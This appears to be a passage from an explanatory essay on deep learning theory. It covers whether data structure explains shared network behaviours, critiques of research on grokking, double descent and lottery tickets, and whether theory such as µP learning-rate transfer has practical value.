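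If networks that are built differently learn much the same thing, the data are the obvious candidate for a common cause. Some researchers conclude that the field needs a theory of data. Simon and colleagues discuss this view among the objections to their programme and have considerable sympathy with it. Simon remarks in the Imbue interview that a transformer's architecture takes comparatively few lines of code to describe, so the complexity must lie mostly in the data. He concludes that theorists should make the model as simple as they can without losing essential behaviour, such as the learning of features, and then ask how it responds to arbitrary data. Kunin says that data are probably the most important part of the explanation, but that theorists sometimes consider them last because they prefer problems that suit their mathematical tools.

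The paper goes further, suggesting that if the inside of a trained network mainly reflects the structure of its data, people who study networks may ultimately be studying that structure. Studying language models could then reveal something about the people who wrote their training text.

Even so, Simon and colleagues think the field needs both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how a model with adjustable parameters learns it. The sparse parity task shows why neither is enough alone. When the label is the product of three entries, a linear classifier that receives only the separate entries can get at most 75% of the possible strings right, however many examples it sees, while the networks that Barak and colleagues trained learned the task perfectly. The data are the same, but only the networks can express the rule. Simon and colleagues leave room for such differences between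 learners. Their open questions include which statistics of a dataset a model learns from, and whether these differ between models or between stages of training.

Data also cannot be the common cause of every shared behaviour, because neither the limit on sharpness nor the angles in neural collapse depend on the details of the data. Data is a more plausible explanation for scaling exponents, which Cagnetta and colleagues predicted for two kinds of transformer from measurements of the text alone. But their prediction assumes that a network uses the correlations it has enough data to detect, and whether it does depends on how it learns.

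## Which phenomena deserve an explanation?

A shared behaviour may have a simple explanation that isn't worth the effort of finding. Simon and colleagues consider a behaviour more worth explaining if many different systems show it. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) instead ask whether an explanation would be useful beyond the phenomenon that prompted it. They argue that research on some of the field's best-known puzzles often neglects this question.

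### Edge cases and the attention they receive

Jeffares and van der Schaar focus on edge cases, which are phenomena that challenge intuition but are not prominent in practical use. Their examples are double descent, grokking and the lottery ticket hypothesis, a claim about small networks hidden inside large ones. If a phenomenon harmed or helped real systems, engineers would want to control it, so explaining it could be valuable even if the explanation applied to nothing else. Edge cases don't give engineers that kind of practical problem, and Jeffares and van der Schaar write that explaining one in isolation may be no more useful than solving a puzzle.

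Jeffares and van der Schaar also measured how much attention these puzzles receive. By June 2025, Google Scholar listed 7,272 citations of the three papers that introduced the puzzles. They then searched the papers accepted at three leading conferences in 2024 for the phrases "double descent", "grokking" and "lottery ticket". At least one phrase appeared in 149 papers at NeurIPS, 132 at ICML and 108 at ICLR.

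These 389 papers show that the topics are well known, but not how much work goes into them, because a paper that mentions grokking once in a survey of earlier work counts as much as one devoted to it. The search also doesn't show how many papers offer the kind of isolated explanation that Jeffares and van der Schaar criticise.

### Explaining two puzzles with prime numbers

A narrow ad hoc hypothesis fits the phenomenon it was devised to explain but has no reliable implications elsewhere. The term comes from the philosophy of science, where Karl Popper criticised people who rescue a theory by adding assumptions that have no testable consequences of their own. A broad explanatory theory, by contrast, concerns something general, such as how error depends on model size, and a surprising observation can force researchers to revise it.

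Jeffares and van der Schaar invented an absurd hypothesis to show how easily a narrow one can fit. They produced double descent in one set of networks and grokking in another, rounded every weight to the nearest whole number, and counted how many were prime. In both cases the count closely tracked test performance, although it used no test labels. Somebody could present this correlation as a unified theory of double descent and grokking, and even propose a training method that encourages prime weights.

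The reason is that neither 0 nor 1 is prime. In the grokking network, most weights start as small fractions, which round to 0. They grow later in training, while test performance is also improving, and some round to 2, 3 or 5. In the double descent experiment, the total number of primes also depends on the number of weights, which increases along the horizontal axis.

We could refute the prime theory with an intervention. If a unit replaces negative numbers with zero, we can double all the weights entering it and halve all the weights leaving it without changing the network's output. An incoming weight of 3.1 would become 6.2, so its rounded value would change from 3, which is prime, to 6, which is not.

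Jeffares and van der Schaar add that the size of the weights, which produced the correlation, may not be a useful explanation either. That seems too pessimistic for grokking. Liu and colleagues' account of weight size made testable predictions, and Prieto and colleagues' results later showed that it was incomplete. A hypothesis that new results can contradict is more useful than one that only fits existing curves.

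An explanation has to be more than accurate, because an exact explanation of every network already exists. A computer can calculate each activation, each gradient and the next update from the weights and the data. This calculation predicts everything the network will do, but an engineer can't use the result to predict what would happen in a different network.

Double descent offers the kind of lesson Jeffares and van der Schaar would prefer. The second descent shows that after a model has begun to overfit, a much larger one may still be better, whereas the textbook U-shaped curve implies that an engineer should stop making the model larger at that point. This lesson changes a general belief about model size and can help engineers who never see a peak in their own results.

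### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Engineers often prune a trained network by removing the weights that seem least important, typically those closest to zero. In 2019 Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, that a large network with random starting weights already contains a much smaller one, the lottery ticket, that can be trained alone to match the full network's accuracy in the same number of steps or fewer.

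A ticket is described by the list of starting weights, θ₀, and a list m of 0s and 1s of the same length. It starts with the weights mᵢθ₀ᵢ, and those with mᵢ = 0 stay at zero throughout training. To find a suitable m, the experimenters trained the full network, pruned it, and noted which weights survived. They then returned the surviving weights to their starting values and trained the smaller network from there. Jeffares and van der Schaar judge that later experiments and proofs strongly support the hypothesis.

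The procedure confirms that tickets exist, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed for training. Suppose a ticket keeps a tenth of the weights, and training compute is proportional to the number of weights. Training the ticket takes 0.1 times as much compute as training the full network, but finding it requires training the full network first, so the total is at least 1.1 times as much. To save compute, engineers would have to identify the ticket before training, and nobody has found a practical way to do so. The results are also sensitive to the training settings, and it is unclear how much modern chips could speed up computation by skipping the missing weights.

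Frankle himself said in 2023 that he didn't think people should still be researching lottery tickets, although he thought the paper held lessons for how to do science. Jeffares and van der Schaar credit the work with indirect benefits, including its influence on methods for pruning networks during and after training. They also see its central intuition, that a small share of the weights matters most, in fine-tuning methods that change only a few parameters and in quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits. They don't establish whether engineers would have developed these methods anyway.

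### Curiosity and forecasts of usefulness

Jeffares and van der Schaar consider three objections to their position. One is that some research needs no practical purpose. They reply that purely curiosity-driven work is less common in deep learning than in pure mathematics or philosophy, and that most deep learning researchers want their work to be useful eventually. As evidence, they cite a study by Birhane and co-workers of the values expressed in machine learning papers. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers and generalisation in 89%, and over half mentioned real-world applications.

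Those figures describe what researchers write, which may differ from why they do the work. Simon and colleagues observe that scientists feel pressure to add an engineering benefit to a paper so that it seems relevant. They advise newcomers to resist this pressure and pursue understanding for its own sake when no practical improvement follows naturally.

Another objection is that researchers already know these puzzles matter mainly for their wider implications. Jeffares and van der Schaar agree that some researchers do, but say many papers still explain one phenomenon without connecting it to anything else or comparing rival explanations. They concede that this judgement is subjective. Their recommendations include publishing negative results, registering predictions before an experiment, and building shared collections of code that reproduce each phenomenon.

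The last objection is that nobody can know in advance which explanations will be useful. The reply is that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one, and that funding bodies rely on such estimates all the time. This is true on average. If 10 of 100 possible projects would prove useful, picking ten at random finds one on average, while a forecaster twice as good as chance finds two with the same number of picks. But if the whole field followed that forecaster, it would miss the other eight.

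The lottery ticket hypothesis shows how forecasts of usefulness can go wrong. In 2019 it suggested that networks could be trained with less compute, so it would have scored well on expected usefulness. But no method for doing so emerged, and the benefits that Jeffares and van der Schaar credit to the hypothesis had other sources.

### Benefits that arrive late

Simon and colleagues note that major sciences have usually taken at least several decades to develop. They also point to steam engines, which engineers built before anyone had a theory of heat and work. The engines helped motivate thermodynamics, which later explained far more than engine efficiency. But steam engines were already important in practice, so their history is a better argument for studying working technology than for studying edge cases.

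Number theory is a better example of a long delay. Euler proved a theorem about remainders in the 18th century, and the inventors of RSA encryption used it in the 1970s. A few such successes don't show how often idle curiosity leads to something useful, because people remember them and forget the theorems nobody used.

An edge case may also be worth explaining before engineers need the explanation, because it can become practical when circumstances change. Double descent over training time seemed irrelevant to language models while developers had enough text to use most of it only once. Developers now repeat text more often, and Hernandez and colleagues found double descent in some runs in which 90% of the tokens were repeats, though that share is far larger than the 10% in their main experiments.

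Jeffares and van der Schaar allow for this by counting usefulness that comes "in the very long term". That makes their criterion fairer but weaker, because researchers can defend almost any project if any distant benefit counts. Counting only near-term benefits, however, could exclude work like Euler's.

One response is to judge different kinds of theory by different standards. In the lecture slides *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory*, Telgarsky distinguishes between analysing existing methods, designing new ones, and doing rigorous mathematics for its own sake. People who analyse existing methods have to accept being behind practice, which pure mathematicians can enjoy. Telgarsky suggests that conferences should protect slower and less popular work, and that senior researchers should state clearly what they will reward when hiring.

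### Four criteria applied to four behaviours

Besides usefulness, researchers choosing a problem can consider how widely a behaviour occurs, whether it could show that one theory is right and another wrong, and whether they have a realistic chance of explaining it. The table applies these criteria to double descent, grokking, plateaus and the edge of stability, using evidence from earlier sections.

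| Behaviour | Breadth of occurrence | Practical importance | Power to discriminate between theories | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double descent | very wide, from linear models to transformers, but good tuning often removes the peak | low in well-tuned training, higher when data repeat | strong against the idea that variance always rises with size, weak between theories of deep networks | exact formulas for regression, none for deep networks |
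| Grokking | many kinds of model, but a narrow range of settings | low so far | strong, because rival accounts predict different effects of the same change | high: runs are small, and researchers have decoded some networks |
| Plateaus | many architectures and tasks, with several causes | uncertain, since the total loss can hide them | weak from the curve alone, strong with interventions | good for two-layer models, poor for deep ones |
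| Edge of stability | most networks tested with full-batch training | indirect, because practice uses small batches | strong, because theory predicts an exact number | good for why sharpness stops rising, poor for why it rises |

The criteria can conflict. Double descent occurs more widely than grokking, but this makes it less useful for choosing between theories of deep networks. Linear regression already produces the peak in test error, so a theory of transformers gains little support by predicting it too. Grokking is good for testing ideas about training, even if engineers never encounter it, because its proposed explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes the initial weights, the weight decay or the loss function.

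A behaviour's practical importance depends on how broadly it is defined. Strictly defined, the edge of stability is where sharpness settles at 2/η under full-batch gradient descent, which practitioners almost never use. The broader tendency of larger learning rates to steer training towards regions of lower curvature also appears with small batches, and Simon and colleagues cite evidence that the learning rate affects how well networks generalise and compress. An artificial setting with an exact law can be the easiest place to study an effect that also matters in practice.

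Jeffares and van der Schaar list low computing costs and a low barrier to entry among the attractions of these puzzles, since a researcher with modest resources can reproduce most of them. Those advantages could also explain why the puzzles are so popular, whatever their value, so tractability calls for some caution. Predicting a scaling exponent is much harder, but it would test a theory more rigorously. One researcher argues in *thoughts on learning mechanics* that the exponent's exact value matters less than how it combines the effects of data, architecture and training in one number. A theory that predicted it correctly would probably have the right basic concepts.

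By these criteria, the edge of stability deserves more of theorists' time than the double descent peak. The exact number gives theories a severe test, no one yet knows why sharpness rises, and every engineer has to choose a learning rate.

### Does theory only re-derive what engineers know?

The 2026 paper by Simon and colleagues prompted a dispute about whether such theory has been useful at all. *Quick Paper Review*, a critique posted online, accepts that there will probably be some theory of training but doubts that it will be broad or useful. Its author thinks the research has mainly led to more research of the same kind, which derives facts experimenters already knew. The author also reports hearing from deep learning engineers that these theories have not helped them with large language models.

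Simon and colleagues had anticipated the complaint. They argue that "local theories" of small parts of the system are already useful, citing as examples scaling laws, rules for setting hyperparameters, methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, and new optimisers. Scaling laws are a weak example, because researchers found them by measurement and still can't fully explain them.

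Deriving a known fact can be a step towards predicting a new one. Engineers had a rule of thumb that doubling the batch size in stochastic gradient descent means the learning rate should double as well. Theorists explained this rule by treating training as a process driven by random noise. Malladi and co-workers extended this approach to adaptive optimisers such as Adam and concluded that the learning rate should grow only as the square root of the batch size, so it should double when the batch size quadruples.

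The main counterexample to the critique, which its author acknowledges, is hyperparameter transfer. A hyperparameter is a setting an engineer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. A laboratory that can afford only one full-size training run has to choose these settings from smaller runs. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) showed how to transfer them using maximal update parameterisation (µP), the scheme mentioned earlier for reusing a narrow network's learning rate in a wide one.

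A rough calculation shows why width matters. Suppose a unit adds up C inputs, each of size about 1. Its random starting weights have a size of about 1/√C, and because their signs are random, many of the terms cancel and the sum is about 1. One step of Adam changes each weight by about η. These changes match the signs of the inputs, so they add up instead of cancelling, and the output changes by about

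C × η

With η = 0.0001, the change is 0.1 in a network of width 1,000, but 1 in a network of width 10,000, which is as large as the output. Dividing the learning rate by ten brings the change back to 0.1. For layers like this, µP therefore makes the learning rate proportional to 1/C. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment with transformers in which the best learning rate fell with width under the standard scheme but stayed almost constant under µP once this scaling was taken into account.

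Engineers seem to use µP. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports that many language models with published recipes used variants of µP, that Llama 4 used an internal technique called MetaP, and that configuration files for Grok-2 suggest µP. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) also cites successful transfer in large language models. This makes it hard to argue that theory has had no practical use, though it doesn't show how much computation µP saved.

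*Quick Paper Review* answers that engineers could have found such rules by experiment, or derived them from a simple model without the elaborate mathematics that accompanied µP. The rough calculation above supports the second claim. But a simple model that gives the right rule is still a theory, and Simon and colleagues themselves recommend simple models over technically complex ones.

### A useful rule with a doubtful explanation

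A more serious difficulty is that µP may work for a different reason than its theory gives. Kosson and colleagues measured updates in language models of different widths and found that weight changes matched the inputs strongly only for a brief period at the start of training. The match can break down when the batch is large relative to the network's width. Once it does, a weight change of the same relative size no longer affects a wide layer's output more than a narrow one's.

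At that stage, networks of different widths need updates that are the same size relative to their weights. With weight decay of strength λ applied in the common way, training eventually reaches a balance in which

relative update size ∝ √(ηλ)

In a network 16 times as wide, µP divides η by 16, which makes the relative updates four times too small. If the engineer also multiplies λ by 16, the product ηλ stays the same, and so do the relative updates. This adjustment is called independent weight decay, and several groups had already found that learning rates transfer well only with it.

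Weight decay therefore undoes µP's scaling for most of training, which improves the transfer. Kosson and colleagues conclude that µP mainly acts as a warmup by keeping the learning rate of wide networks low at the start, and they could largely replace it with a stronger explicit warmup. Simon and colleagues concede that the theory behind µP describes infinitely wide networks and does not fully explain how well the method works.

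Whether this counts against theory depends on what one expects from it. The original derivation gave engineers a useful rule, though its reasoning was partly wrong. But the correction is also theoretical. It explains why transfer needs independent weight decay, a requirement engineers had found by trial and error, and led to a new method that Kosson and colleagues could test.

A purely empirical approach can also do better. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained mixture-of-experts models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters and fitted a formula for the best learning rate:

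η = 38.46 × N^(−0.2219) × D^(−0.3509)

Here N is the model's size and D the amount of training data. Ten times as many parameters lower the best rate by about 40%, and ten times as much data lowers it by about 55%. Models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens, did better on tests of knowledge in English and Chinese when the rate came from the fitted formula than when it came from an extended version of µP.

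This supports the claim that engineers can manage without the theory, at least in that setting. But it is one team's result for one type of architecture, and the formula gives no reason to expect the same constants in another. Fitting the formula also required training models of several sizes at many learning rates.

The two approaches can work together. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) uses µP to set the learning rate across widths and a separate cube-root rule for the length of training. Under that rule, training eight times as long halves the best learning rate. Zhou and colleagues' fitted formula gives nearly the same result, reducing the rate to 48% of its original value. An exponent that recurs in separate studies is a natural thing for theorists to explain, and an explanation could help engineers predict when the exponent will differ.
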